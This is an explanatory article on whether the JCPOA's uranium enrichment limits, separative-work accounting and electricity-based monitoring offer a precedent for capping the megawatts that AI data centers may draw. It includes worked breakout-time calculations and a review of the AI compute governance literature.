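# Uranium enrichment limits as a precedent for limiting the power of AI data centers

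## Enrichment, AI computing and the argument for comparing them

Uranium enrichment raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 in uranium. Slightly enriched uranium fuels most of the world's power reactors, and highly enriched uranium can form the core of a nuclear weapon. Governments have therefore tried for decades to limit who may enrich uranium, how far and how much. The 2015 Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) set some of the most detailed limits on a single country. Under the agreement, Iran accepted caps on its enrichment program in return for relief from sanctions.

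In recent years, researchers who study artificial intelligence (AI) governance have compared enrichment plants to the data centers where companies build and run AI models. Some people now ask whether governments could limit AI much as they limit enrichment, by capping how many megawatts (MW) of electrical power those data centers may draw.

### How one plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material

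Natural uranium consists almost entirely of two isotopes, which are atoms of the same element that differ in mass. About 99.3% is uranium-238 and about 0.7% is uranium-235 (U-235), whose nuclei split readily enough to sustain the chain reaction in most reactors and in a uranium bomb. The enrichment level is the percentage of U-235. It is 3–5% in most reactor fuel and about 90% in weapons-grade uranium.

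The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a plant has to separate them by their small difference in mass. Most modern plants use gas centrifuges, cylinders that spin uranium in gas form at very high speed. The heavier U-238 drifts toward the wall, leaving the gas near the center slightly richer in U-235. Each machine enriches the gas only slightly, so operators pipe many centrifuges together into a cascade, in which each stage enriches the gas further. Enriched uranium comes out at one end of the cascade and depleted uranium, called tails, at the other.

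Centrifuges have no built-in enrichment limit, and the early stages of enrichment take most of the effort. About one in 140 atoms of natural uranium is U-235. To reach 4%, a plant must remove about 115 of the other 139 atoms, leaving one atom of U-235 in 25. To go from there to 90%, it must remove only about 24 more. This rough arithmetic ignores the U-235 that a real plant loses to the tails, but the standard measure of enrichment effort, the separative work unit (SWU), accounts for that loss and gives a similar picture. A state with a large stock of reactor-grade uranium has therefore already done most of the work of making bomb material, and it can do the rest with the same kind of machine.

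The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, defines a "significant quantity" of highly enriched uranium as an amount containing 25 kg of U-235, its working figure for what one bomb may need. Negotiators also use breakout time, which is how long a state would need to produce one significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium with its existing enrichment capacity and uranium stock. A state can also make a bomb with plutonium from reactors, which a limit on centrifuges does not restrict.

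### AI chips, training and running

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) names three technical inputs to AI: data, algorithms and computing power, or compute. The compute comes from specialized chips. Many of these are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed to draw images on screens and which turned out to suit the arithmetic of neural networks. The paper estimates that AI chips of the kind used in large data centers made up fewer than one in 400,000 of the chips produced in 2022.

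Developers use these chips to train models and to run them. In training, they pass large amounts of data through a model and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. The usual measure of a training run is its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Training an advanced model occupies tens of thousands of chips and produces a file of weights. Running the model, or inference, uses those weights to answer questions or carry out tasks. Running one copy takes far less computing than training, but a company may run so many copies at once that the total is large. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape*, an article on a markets site, puts inference at roughly two-thirds of all AI computing in 2026, though this is only a rough indication.

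The same chips can train AI models and serve them to customers, and both jobs use electricity for computing and for removing the heat it produces. Facility power, the most natural measure for a megawatt cap, includes both the computing and the cooling. Some outward signs of the two jobs do differ. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) point out in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* that chips serving customers need constant internet traffic, while chips in a training run usually read data stored on site.

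An AI data center's power use tracks its computing fairly closely because its chips run around the clock. The Institute for Progress' *Special Compute Zones* explains that owners have to run them constantly because the chips are in short supply and cost far more than the electricity they use. In 2024 the Leverhulme Centre compared the power consumption of these sites to that of a small town, and Amazon has a 960 MW campus beside a nuclear power station. All data centers together, including those not used for AI, used 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024 and could reach 3% by 2030, according to International Energy Agency figures cited in *Will data centres go nuclear?* (Green, 2026).

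### How researchers came to compare compute with uranium

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines how states have checked one another's compliance with nuclear agreements and whether they could check an agreement on AI. The similarities Baker found are mostly practical. Both fields have equipment with legitimate and forbidden uses. In both, inspectors would enter sites that hold secrets, deal with companies as well as governments, and contend with a determined state's efforts to hide a violation. They could also keep accounts of a physical item, uranium in one case and advanced chips in the other.

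Baker also listed differences, most of which make an AI agreement harder to reach or verify. Governments negotiated nuclear inspections after seeing what nuclear weapons do, while some of the risks of AI are still speculative. Centrifuges that make weapons-grade uranium scatter distinctive particles that inspectors can detect at some distance, and he saw no obvious counterpart for AI. Inspectors of AI might also have to judge what software is doing from limited access to code, chips or models, which nuclear inspectors have never had to do. One difference makes an AI agreement easier to verify, because far fewer companies can make advanced chips than can supply the nuclear trade. He left open how much inspection an AI agreement would need and how much secret information inspectors would have to see.

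Baker was cautiously optimistic that, with preparation, the foreseeable problems would shrink to a size that states had managed before. That preparation would be considerable. Engineers would have to develop ways of checking chips without exposing what the chips are working on, and governments would have to build a first, incomplete inspection system that they could strengthen later. Baker had in mind rules on large training runs, checked through mechanisms built into the chips. A limit on megawatts would involve different measurements, so his optimism does not automatically apply to it.

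Sastry and colleagues devote an appendix to what they call the compute–uranium analogy, and this appendix has become the usual reference on the subject. They compare the production of enriched uranium with the production of AI models. Miners and processors turn ore into yellowcake, a uranium concentrate, and enrichment plants then produce low-enriched or highly enriched uranium. Factories turn raw materials into chips, and developers use the chips to train a model that falls below or above some level of capability. Each step is long, difficult and expensive, and outsiders might be able to monitor it. The final products of both chains can serve safe or harmful purposes.

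The appendix therefore argues that governments could track chips from the factory to the data center with methods similar to those that have, more or less, managed the risks of enrichment: records, inspections, export controls, serial numbers and remote monitoring. Chips may even be easier to track in one respect, because some steps in their production depend on a single company, whereas between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a body of exporting states. The authors also partly credit the nuclear regime for the fact that nobody has ever carried out an act of nuclear terrorism, but concede that North Korea built up its capacity partly through illegal networks.

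The same appendix is frank about where the likeness fails:

- Enriched uranium has a fairly narrow range of uses, which an inspector can infer from the material. A highly capable model can serve almost any purpose.
- Chips are not radioactive. Customs officers cannot detect them as they can detect nuclear material, and many inspection methods that depend on radiation have no equivalent.
- The nuclear regime took decades of political struggle and grew in response to crises, which left a patchwork of rules. Its success is not something that governments could quickly copy.
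- Nobody can copy enriched uranium, but anyone can copy a file. Knowledge of bomb design has often not been enough to give a state a bomb. Published model weights, on the other hand, would let a person with moderate expertise skip the computing that training required.

Copying seems the most serious of these problems, because limits on data centers can slow the development of new models but cannot remove models already in circulation.

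The main diagram matches chips with uranium, but a footnote to the appendix says that chips are where the process happens and data is the material they process. A chip then resembles a centrifuge, and a data center resembles an enrichment plant. Later writers have used both versions. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, proposes that governments treat advanced chips as they treat enriched uranium, which suggests counting and guarding them as material. Haydn Belfield, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, reprinted the diagram in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which argues for an international AI agency. A megawatt limit makes sense only if chips are compared to centrifuges, because it restricts how fast a plant can work, not what the plant contains.

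Power use can also serve as evidence in the comparison. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares monitoring a data center's power to environmental sampling, in which the IAEA collects stray particles, and compares controls on the chip supply chain to restrictions on enrichment. Baker's view that AI has no real counterpart to the particles seems more persuasive here, because enriched particles point to enrichment, while a large electrical load could belong to many kinds of business.

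The comparison has since spread beyond research papers. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, often mentions the IAEA when asked how to regulate AI, and the CIA director, John Ratcliffe, has drawn the same parallel, according to *„Norocul se poate epuiza”. Bomba atomică nu este un model*, a report by the Romanian news outlet Digi24. The report covers an analysis that finds the nuclear model misleading.

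Concrete proposals for limits have mostly counted operations or chips. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required reports on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and the European Union's AI Act imposes extra requirements for models above 10<sup>25</sup>. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a draft treaty by Andrea Miotti and a co-author, would ban developing AI systems with more than a set amount of computing. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the United States and China lead a coalition to restrict the scale of training.

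Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act in March 2026. According to *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment* (Heffernan, 2026), an opinion piece hostile to the bill, it would freeze the building and upgrading of AI data centers until Congress passed laws on AI safety, electricity bills, union jobs and other matters. A site can count as an AI data center if it has a capacity above 20 MW and either dense server racks or liquid cooling. The 20 MW figure therefore helps determine which buildings the freeze covers, but it does not cap the total power AI may use.

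### Five premises behind a power cap

An argument from the enrichment precedent to a cap on megawatts needs five premises.

1. One physical capacity is a bottleneck to the feared product. A state that wants a uranium bomb has to enrich uranium, however good its physicists are. For AI, the claim is that nobody can build the most dangerous models without computing on a scale that takes many megawatts. Heim and colleagues report that the computing behind notable AI systems has doubled roughly every six months since 2010, and that the most notable systems tend to be those that used the most. This is good evidence that computing matters, though weaker evidence that nothing can replace it.

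2. Outsiders can count that capacity. Inspectors can count centrifuges. A utility can see a data center's load, but *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, cautions that a steady 10 MW load does not by itself identify a site as an AI facility.

3. Limiting the capacity sets a minimum time to the product. This is the idea of breakout time, and negotiators value it because it gives other states time to respond. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) carries the term over to secret data centers and secret chip production, but as a list of questions for future research, without estimates.

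4. The parties can keep better machines from defeating the limit. A stronger centrifuge does more work than an older one, so the JCPOA restricted the models that Iran could use as well as their number. Newer chips perform more operations for each watt, and Sastry and colleagues expect progress in hardware and software to wear down many compute-based controls over time.

5. The product needs a fixed amount of the capped thing. The IAEA can work with 25 kg because physics sets the scale of a bomb. *Superintelligence Strategy* claims something similar for AI, that computing determines capability much as the quantity of fissile material influences a weapon's yield. Critics dispute this, and Heim and colleagues themselves note that the computing needed for any given capability keeps falling.

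These premises depend on one another, and a simple division shows how. The minimum time to a product is the work that the product needs divided by the rate at which the plant can work. For enrichment, both numbers are in SWU. For an AI model, if a developer devotes a whole site to one training run,

minimum time = FLOP needed ÷ (power × performance per watt)

where performance per watt is the number of operations per second that the site delivers for each watt it draws. A megawatt cap fixes only the power. If new chips double the performance per watt, the minimum time halves, and if better algorithms then halve the FLOP needed, it falls to a quarter of what it was, although the data center still draws exactly the power that the cap allows.

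## Separative work: how enrichment capacity is measured

Breakout estimates for uranium depend on the separative work unit (SWU), which measures the size of an enrichment job. A plant's capacity is measured in SWU per year. The algebra behind the unit's definition helps to show which parts of a breakout estimate come from physics and which come from assumptions.

### Two balances and a value function

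Let F, P and W be the masses, in kilograms, of the feed that enters an enrichment plant and of the enriched product and the tails that leave it, and let x<sub>F</sub>, x<sub>P</sub> and x<sub>W</sub> be their shares of U-235, written as fractions, so that 90% is 0.9. The plant neither creates nor destroys uranium, so the total mass must balance, and so must the mass of U-235:

F = P + W

F·x<sub>F</sub> = P·x<sub>P</sub> + W·x<sub>W</sub>

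Together these equations give the feed needed for each kilogram of product:

F/P = (x<sub>P</sub> − x<sub>W</sub>) ÷ (x<sub>F</sub> − x<sub>W</sub>)

In *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, the physicist John Holdren (2026) calculates how much natural uranium is needed to make reactor fuel enriched to 5%. With natural uranium at 0.7% and tails at 0.3%, each kilogram of fuel takes 11.75 kg. Any plant operating at those three percentages needs the same amount, whatever machines it uses. The mass balances therefore determine how much uranium is needed, but not how much effort it takes to enrich it.

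The British physicist Paul Dirac supplied the missing part in the 1940s. As the physicist Jeremy Bernstein recounts in *Another Dirac* (2010), Dirac worked out the basic theory on which later centrifuge designers built. It assigns a number, the value V, to a kilogram of uranium at each enrichment level x:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x/(1 − x))

where ln is the natural logarithm. The separative work in a job is the value of what comes out minus the value of what went in:

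SWU = P·V(x<sub>P</sub>) + W·V(x<sub>W</sub>) − F·V(x<sub>F</sub>)

V is zero for a half-and-half mixture and rises toward either pure isotope. It is 1.76 for weapons-grade uranium at 90%, 4.89 for natural uranium and 5.77 for tails at 0.3%. The tails have the highest value, even though they are waste, because V measures only how far a mixture is from half-and-half, and they are 99.7% U-238.

The value function V follows from the requirement that a centrifuge be counted as doing the same amount of separative work per year wherever it sits in the plant. One pass through a centrifuge shifts the U-235 share by an amount proportional to x(1 − x), which is tiny when the gas is nearly all U-238 and largest when the two isotopes are present equally. To offset this difference, V must curve most sharply where a pass shifts the share least, and specifically its second derivative must equal 1/[x(1 −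 x)]². *SWU for You and Me* (Bernstein, 2009) derives Dirac's function by integrating this condition. The constants of integration do not affect the separative work, because they cancel under the two mass balances.

A centrifuge can therefore have a single rating in SWU per year that holds, at least roughly, for any enrichment job. The work of successive jobs also adds up, so enriching uranium in two steps takes the same total work as enriching it in one, provided the concentration of uranium-235 in the tails stays the same.

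Because V is a pure number, SWU comes out in kilograms, which misleads people because it doesn't measure an amount of any material. A plant can use 5,400 SWU to turn natural uranium into about 28 kg enriched to 90% or about 1,150 kg enriched to 3.67%, in each case with 0.3% tails. Enrichers sell separative work as a service. A power company supplies natural uranium and pays for each SWU. The spot price fell from $160 in 2010 to $60 in March 2016 and was $92 in March 2022, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*.

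### From natural uranium to one significant quantity

Olli Heinonen, who formerly ran inspections at the IAEA, estimates in *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time* (2015) that enriching natural uranium to one significant quantity of weapons-grade material takes about 5,000 SWU. Many breakout estimates start from a similar figure. His figure can be checked with the separative work formula.

At 90% enrichment, a significant quantity (25 kg of U-235) is 27.8 kg of uranium, which Heinonen rounds to 27. This example uses natural uranium with 0.7% U-235 and tails with 0.3%.

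1. Each kilogram of product needs (0.9 − 0.003) ÷ (0.007 − 0.003) = 224.25 kg of feed. For 27.8 kg of product, the plant takes in about 6,229 kg of natural uranium and leaves about 6,201 kg of tails.
2. The values are 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.885 for the feed.
3. Multiplying each mass by its value gives about 49 for the product, 35,790 for the tails and 30,430 for the feed. The separative work is 49 + 35,790 − 30,430, or about 5,400 SWU.

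The product contributes almost nothing to the total. Nearly all of it comes from the small difference between two very large numbers, the values of the tails and the feed, so the total depends heavily on how much U-235 the operator leaves in the tails. At 0.4% tails, the same 27.8 kg takes only about 4,800 SWU, but the plant then needs about 8,300 kg of natural uranium. Heinonen's fact sheet gives no tails figure, and his 5,000 SWU lies between these two results.

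Holdren notes that operators usually choose tails between 0.2% and 0.4%, going higher when uranium is cheap and enrichment is expensive. According to the World Nuclear Association, producing a kilogram of 5% fuel takes 7.9 SWU and 10.4 kg of natural uranium at 0.25% tails, or 8.9 SWU and 9.4 kg at 0.20%. A state that wanted a bomb quickly and had plenty of natural uranium would presumably accept higher tails to save time.

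The estimate also depends on how much uranium a bomb is assumed to need. *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* (Lincy and Milhollin, 2025), from the Iran Watch website, puts the work at about 4,000 SWU, using the same 0.3% tails but assuming that 20 kg of 90% enriched uranium is enough for one weapon. The significant quantity is a larger and more conventional figure. The IAEA defines it as an approximate amount, and the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* objects to the common habit of calling it a minimum.

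A civil program needs far more separative work than a bomb does. Holdren estimates that enriching a year's fuel for one large power reactor takes about 146,000 SWU, enough for some 27 significant quantities. Any country that could fuel even one such reactor from its own centrifuges would therefore have ample capacity for weapons.

### Feed that is already enriched

The same formula shows how much a stock of enriched uranium would help a state that wants a bomb. Strategic Simplicity's blog post *Coming Up Short* gives deliberately rough breakout estimates for Iran, starting from uranium at 3.67%, the highest level that the JCPOA allowed. With tails at 1.5%, each kilogram of 90% uranium takes about 40 kg of this feed and about 40 SWU, so 25 kg takes about 1,000 SWU. A significant quantity, 27.8 kg of 90% uranium, takes about 1,100 SWU.

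An earlier step in the post contains a slip. It states that making a kilogram of 3.67% uranium takes 8.5 kg of natural uranium and 4.7 SWU, assuming tails of 0.003%. Those figures match tails of 0.3%, which is 0.003 as a fraction. Tails of 0.003% would require about 5.3 kg of natural uranium and 22 SWU.

The choice of 1.5% tails matters more. With 0.3% tails, the work from 3.67% feed would rise from 1,100 to about 1,900 SWU, while the feed needed would fall from about 1,130 kg to 740 kg. At 0.3%, the work of the two stages also adds up exactly to the 5,400 SWU of the direct route, since making the 740 kg of 3.67% uranium took about 3,500 SWU and enriching it further takes the other 1,900. About 65% of the work was therefore complete before the dash began. Holdren finds that 71% is complete for uranium at 5%, with the same tails.

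Uranium already at 60% needs very little further work to reach 90%. With 20% tails, each kilogram at 90% takes 1.75 kg of feed and 2.24 SWU, so a significant quantity takes about 62 SWU. The state would keep the tails and could enrich them again. With 0.3% tails, a significant quantity takes about 126 SWU. Lincy and Milhollin calculate 96 SWU for their 20 kg, or about 133 for a full significant quantity. They assume 1% tails and treat the feed as 54%, because the IAEA describes Iran's stock as enriched "up to" 60%.

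| Feed | Tails | Feed needed | Work for one significant quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, 0.7% | 0.3% | 6,230 kg | 5,400 SWU |
| Natural, 0.7% | 0.4% | 8,300 kg | 4,800 SWU |
| 3.67% | 0.3% | 740 kg | 1,900 SWU |
| 3.67% | 1.5% | 1,130 kg | 1,100 SWU |
| 60% | 0.3% | 42 kg | 126 SWU |
| 60% | 20% | 49 kg | 62 SWU |

A plant with a capacity of 5,000 SWU per year would take about 13 months to do the work in the first row, under three months for the fourth and less than a week for the last. Holdren, citing a leaked IAEA report, puts Iran's stock of 60% enriched uranium before the strikes of June 2025 at 440 kg. He calculates that enriching all of it to 93% would take about 1,500 SWU. That is less than a third of the work needed to produce one significant quantity from natural uranium, and it would yield about ten significant quantities.

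These times are minimums, because operators also need time to rearrange a plant for a new job. Strategic Simplicity calculates nine months for the JCPOA case, and the post relies on rearrangement time to bring the total closer to a year. Unstated assumptions can change an estimate just as much. Heinonen estimated in 2015 that Iran's 9,000 working centrifuges, at 1 SWU per year each, would need six to seven months from natural uranium and three months from its 3.5% stock. Dividing 5,000 SWU by that capacity gives the first figure. For the second, the formula gives about six weeks with 1.5% tails and about two and a half months with 0.3% tails, so Heinonen probably assumed low tails.

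### Rated and observed output

The formula gives the amount of separative work a job requires, but only measurement can establish how much a given centrifuge does per year. Estimates for Iran's oldest model, the IR-1, differ. *Another Dirac* puts the theoretical limit for the kind of centrifuge Iran was using at about 5 SWU per year, and actual output at no more than half that. *Technical Implications of Trump's JCPOA Announcement* (Simon Henderson, 2018) cites a US government rating of about 2 SWU per year for the Pakistani P-1, on which the IR-1 was based.

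Before outsiders had much operating data, they inferred the IR-1's output from official remarks and from what they knew of the P-1. Arms Control Wonk (2009), a specialist blog, described an ongoing dispute between two groups of American analysts and concluded that public data were not enough to determine a single number. Arms Control Wonk (2010) compiled published estimates, including figures for actual output that ranged from about 1.4 to 2.7 SWU per year, most of them from 2006.

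Inspectors recorded lower output. Albright and Walrond (2011), in *Performance of the IR-1 Centrifuge at Natanz*, divided the separative work in the plant's enriched uranium by the number of centrifuges receiving gas. Between late 2007 and August 2011, the average ranged from 0.43 to 0.99 SWU per year per machine. In the last of those years, Iran needed 5,860 machines to make as much enriched uranium as 4,820 would have made a year earlier. Albright and Walrond suggest several causes, including ageing machines, poor manufacture and lasting damage from Stuxnet, the malware that had destroyed about 1,000 of the plant's centrifuges. The averages somewhat understate what the machines could do, because some centrifuges in the count may have been idle and the calculation leaves out roughly a tenth of the work, which ended up in tanks of rejected gas.

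Later models show a similar gap. Albright and Burkhard (2022), in *The IR-6 Centrifuge Needs Further Development*, found that the IR-6 achieved about half of its theoretical output as a single machine.

SWU figures can be confusing because analysts may count the kilograms in separative work as uranium or as uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges spin, which is about one and a half times as heavy as the uranium in it. In 2014 Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of Iran's atomic energy organization, said the IR-1 had a nominal output of over 3 SWU and a practical output below 2. The Washington Institute's *How to Make Sure Iran's One-Year Nuclear Breakout Time Does Not Shrink*, by Heinonen and Henderson, interprets his figures as kilograms of the gas, which makes the practical output about 1.3 SWU of uranium. The same conversion makes his nominal figure about 2, in line with the American rating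 of the P-1.

These differences directly affect breakout time. The Washington Institute reports that American officials credited the IR-1 with 0.9 to 1.0 SWU per year, while Iranian officials put it at 0.66. To do 5,000 SWU of work from natural uranium, the 5,060 machines that the agreement allowed to enrich uranium would need 18 months at the Iranian figure, 12 months at 1.0 and nine months at Salehi's 1.3. Heinonen and Henderson themselves estimated seven or eight months using Salehi's figure. They concluded that Iran's installed capacity should stay at or below 5,000 SWU per year, however many machines that meant. Such a limit is closer to what negotiators care about, but SWU are harder to count than machines because the parties must agree on how much each machine does.

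### Electricity as a stand-in for output

A plant's power supply seems easier to monitor than its separative work, and it was a reasonable guide to the separative work of the first enrichment plants. Those plants used gaseous diffusion, which forces uranium gas through porous barriers that the lighter molecules cross slightly more often. Pumping the gas through many barriers takes a lot of electricity. The World Nuclear Association gives about 2,500 kWh per SWU for diffusion, and ENEA (2007), Italy's energy research agency, gives 2,400–2,500.

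The French diffusion plant at Tricastin needed the output of three to four nuclear reactor units to run at full capacity, according to La Radioactivité's *The first enrichment process, a large consumer of electricity*. While diffusion was the only method, the site adds, its demand for power kept enrichment out of reach of middle-sized countries.

Centrifuges ended that. The World Nuclear Association puts modern machines at 40–50 kWh per SWU, and ENEA puts them at 50–60. Holdren reports 100–150 kWh for modern commercial machines. The sources do not explain the difference, which may come partly from what each counts as part of the plant. Iran's older machines may well use more than any of these. The average power draw of a 5,000 SWU-per-year plant running around the clock works out as follows.

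| Process | Electricity per SWU | Average draw at 5,000 SWU per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion (World Nuclear Association, ENEA) | 2,400–2,500 kWh | 1,370–1,430 kW |
| Centrifuges (World Nuclear Association) | 40–50 kWh | 23–29 kW |
| Centrifuges (ENEA) | 50–60 kWh | 29–34 kW |
| Centrifuges (Holdren) | 100–150 kWh | 57–86 kW |

Even by Holdren's figures, a centrifuge plant that can make roughly one significant quantity a year draws less than a tenth of a megawatt, which is less than many commercial buildings draw.

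Suppose governments in the diffusion era had agreed to limit a country to 5,000 SWU per year by capping its enrichment plants at 1.43 MW. The cap would have worked for as long as the country used diffusion. After a switch to centrifuges at 50 kWh per SWU, the same 1.43 MW would have supported 250,000 SWU per year, enough for about 46 significant quantities from natural uranium. At Holdren's upper figure of 150 kWh, it would still have supported about 15. A SWU limit would still have worked after the switch, because the separative work needed for a bomb's worth of uranium does not depend on the machine. A megawatt cap on data centers has the same weakness as the cap on enrichment plants, because it allows more computation as performance per watt improves.

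American intelligence used electricity as a proxy for enrichment during the Cold War. Henry Lowenhaupt writes in *The Decryption of a Picture*, a declassified CIA history, that a plant's output of bomb material is directly proportional to the power it consumes. In 1958 his colleague Charles Reeves began with a censored magazine photograph of a control room in the Urals and spent months matching the symbols on its wall to power stations and transmission lines. By April 1959 he estimated that the diffusion plant at Verkh Neyvinsk was supplied with 1,000 MW, give or take 15%. U-2 photographs taken that summer showed that his estimate was about 10% too high.

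Estimating enrichment output from power use was harder. Oleg Bukharin (2004), in *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*, recounts that by 1965 American analysts had fairly accurate figures for the power going into Soviet diffusion plants but were very unsure how efficiently the plants used it, so their estimates of output were weak. If Verkh Neyvinsk used 2,500 kWh per SWU, 1,000 MW would yield about 3.5 million SWU per year, but nobody outside the Soviet program knew how much energy the plant actually used per SWU.

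The analysts also missed the Soviet move to centrifuges. Reeves's estimate had a margin of error of 150 MW, enough to run centrifuges with a capacity of about 26 million SWU per year at modern efficiency. Early Soviet machines were surely less efficient, but even if they used ten times the electricity per SWU, 150 MW would have supported 2.6 million SWU per year, about three-quarters of what the diffusion plant might have been producing. A pilot centrifuge plant had been running since 1957 at Novouralsk, the site the CIA knew as Verkh Neyvinsk. In 1964 a National Intelligence Estimate judged from the size of the Soviet diffusion complex that significant centrifuge production was unlikely, but by that year the full industrial centrifuge plant at Novouralsk was operating.

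## What the 2015 Iran agreement limited

Iran reached the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) on July 14, 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. The agreement limited how many centrifuges Iran could run, how far it could enrich uranium and how much enriched uranium it could keep. Together these limits were meant to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for one bomb. Negotiators did not have to estimate Iran's enrichment capacity from its plants' power supply, because IAEA inspectors already had access to the plants and could count the centrifuges.

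### The terms

By mid-2015 Iran had installed nearly 18,500 IR-1 centrifuges and about 1,000 of the more powerful IR-2m, but only about 9,900 of the IR-1s and none of the IR-2ms were enriching uranium. It also held about 7.6 tons of low-enriched uranium as gas and 2.4 tons as oxide. These figures come from the chapter *Uranium* in *The Iran Nuclear Deal* (2015), a guide from Harvard's Belfer Center whose contributors disagreed about parts of the deal.

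The detailed terms are in *Annex I*, published by the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service. Iran could keep 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges enriching uranium at Natanz, its main plant, in no more than 30 cascades. Another 1,044 IR-1s could stay at Fordow, a smaller underground plant, provided that no uranium remained there. Up to 348 of these could separate isotopes of other elements, and the rest had to stand idle. Summaries of the agreement usually give the total of 6,104 installed machines.

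Iran could keep its other centrifuges, more than 13,000 of them, but had to store them in a hall at Natanz under continuous IAEA monitoring. It could take an IR-1 out only to replace one that had failed, and it could build new IR-1s only if this reserve fell to 500. At the end of year 8 it could start making IR-6 and IR-8 centrifuges without rotors, the spinning part, at up to 200 of each model per year. After year 10 it could make complete ones at the same rate.

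| Subject | Limit | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | 5,060 IR-1s, all at Natanz | 10 years |
| Centrifuges at Fordow | 1,044 IR-1s, with no uranium on site | 15 years |
| Enrichment level | 3.67% | 15 years |
| Stock of enriched uranium | 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride at up to 3.67%, or the equivalent in other forms | 15 years |
| New IR-1s | Only to maintain a reserve of 500 | 10 years |
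| Enrichment method | Gas centrifuges only | 10 years |
| Separation of plutonium from spent fuel | None | 15 years |

The stock limit of 300 kg applied to the mass of uranium hexafluoride gas, so it allowed only about 203 kg of uranium. Iran had to sell any excess abroad in return for natural uranium, or dilute it back to the natural level. It would have had to do so often, because Albright (2015), in *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA)*, testimony to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, estimated that about 5,000 IR-1 centrifuges would produce some 100 kg of the gas a month, enough to reach the limit in three months. The agreement therefore limited how much low-enriched uranium Iran could keep, but not how much it could produce each year.

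The parties also had to settle what counted toward the stockpile cap. Russian-made fuel assemblies for Russian-supplied reactors did not count. Fuel that Iran made itself could be exempt if a technical group of the parties agreed that Iran could not readily turn it back into gas. David Albright, head of the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, saw this exception as a way around the cap. He urged the United States to refuse it for almost everything except fuel for the Arak research reactor.

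The annex contains one limit in megawatts. It required Iran to redesign the Arak reactor, which could have produced plutonium for weapons, and limit its heat output to 20 MW. A reactor makes plutonium as it produces heat, so with a given type of fuel, its plutonium output is roughly proportional to its power. Arms Control Association (2021), a fact sheet from a Washington group that supported the deal, gives estimates by Princeton researchers. The original 40 MW design, running on natural uranium, would have produced about 6.5 kg of plutonium a year, and the 20 MW redesign, running on enriched uranium, would produce about 1 kg. Halving the power accounts for a factor of two in this reduction and changing the fuel for the remaining factor of about three, so the power limit did less than the fuel requirement. Iran also agreed to ship the spent fuel abroad.

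A clause on heavy water, which some reactors use, caused an early dispute. In the annex, Iran's needs "are estimated to be 130 metric tonnes", which sounds more like a forecast than a cap. When Iran exceeded that figure in 2016, it argued that the figure was a guideline. The Joint Commission, where the parties settled disputes, decided that it was binding.

### Why the text counts machines

Both sides had argued about enrichment capacity measured in SWU. On July 7, 2014, Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, told officials that the West wanted Iran to accept 10,000 SWU and that Iran needed 190,000, though perhaps not within the next five years. The Iran Primer's *Latest on Nuke Talks* (2014) reproduces his remarks. The next day, in *Iran to need 190,000 nuclear centrifuges in future* (2014), the Russian state news agency TASS reported both figures as numbers of centrifuges.

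That slip hardly matters for the IR-1, which does about 1 SWU per year, but it matters for later models. The IR-2m achieved about 3.7 SWU per year in a full cascade, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016), so about 51,000 of those machines could supply 190,000 SWU per year.

During the talks, the Arms Control Association expected the two sides to limit the program's overall capacity but not the number of machines, because Iran wanted to develop more efficient centrifuges. The main body of the final text, reprinted in The Iran Primer's *The Final Deal*, limits Iran's "total installed uranium enrichment capacity" at Natanz but expresses it as a number of machines, 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges.

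The agreement gives no reason for limiting the number of IR-1 centrifuges instead of their total enrichment capacity, measured in separative work units (SWU). A likely reason is that inspectors can count machines without agreeing on each one's output, and Iranian and American officials disagreed by about a third over the output of the IR-1. Because the agreement named the model, the count was a reasonable substitute for SWU as long as the IR-1's output didn't increase.

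Several other clauses protected that assumption. Iran had to keep the cascades in their existing configuration, so it could not rearrange them to get more enrichment out of the same machines. Iran and the IAEA also had to agree on a procedure for measuring the performance of the IR-1, IR-2m and IR-4. The Belfer guide's chapter interprets this to mean that a significantly improved IR-1 would have broken the cap even if the number of machines stayed the same. Iran could use only gas centrifuges, so it could not switch to lasers or another method that a count of centrifuges would have missed.

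A megawatt limit on data centers that did not name the chips inside would have none of these protections.

### How three limits added up to a year

The separative work formula closely approximates the official estimate. The calculation below assumes that Iran wanted one significant quantity (27.8 kg of uranium at 90%), had plenty of natural uranium, left 0.3% tails and got 1 SWU per year from each of its 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges, for a total of 5,060 SWU per year.

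1. Iran would start with its permitted stock, which contained 203 kg of uranium at 3.67%. Enriching all of it would yield about 7.6 kg of weapons-grade uranium, a little over a quarter of what it needed, and would take about 525 SWU.
2. It would have to make the other 20.2 kg from natural uranium, which would take about 3,925 SWU.
3. The total is about 4,450 SWU. At 5,060 SWU per year, this takes 10.6 months.

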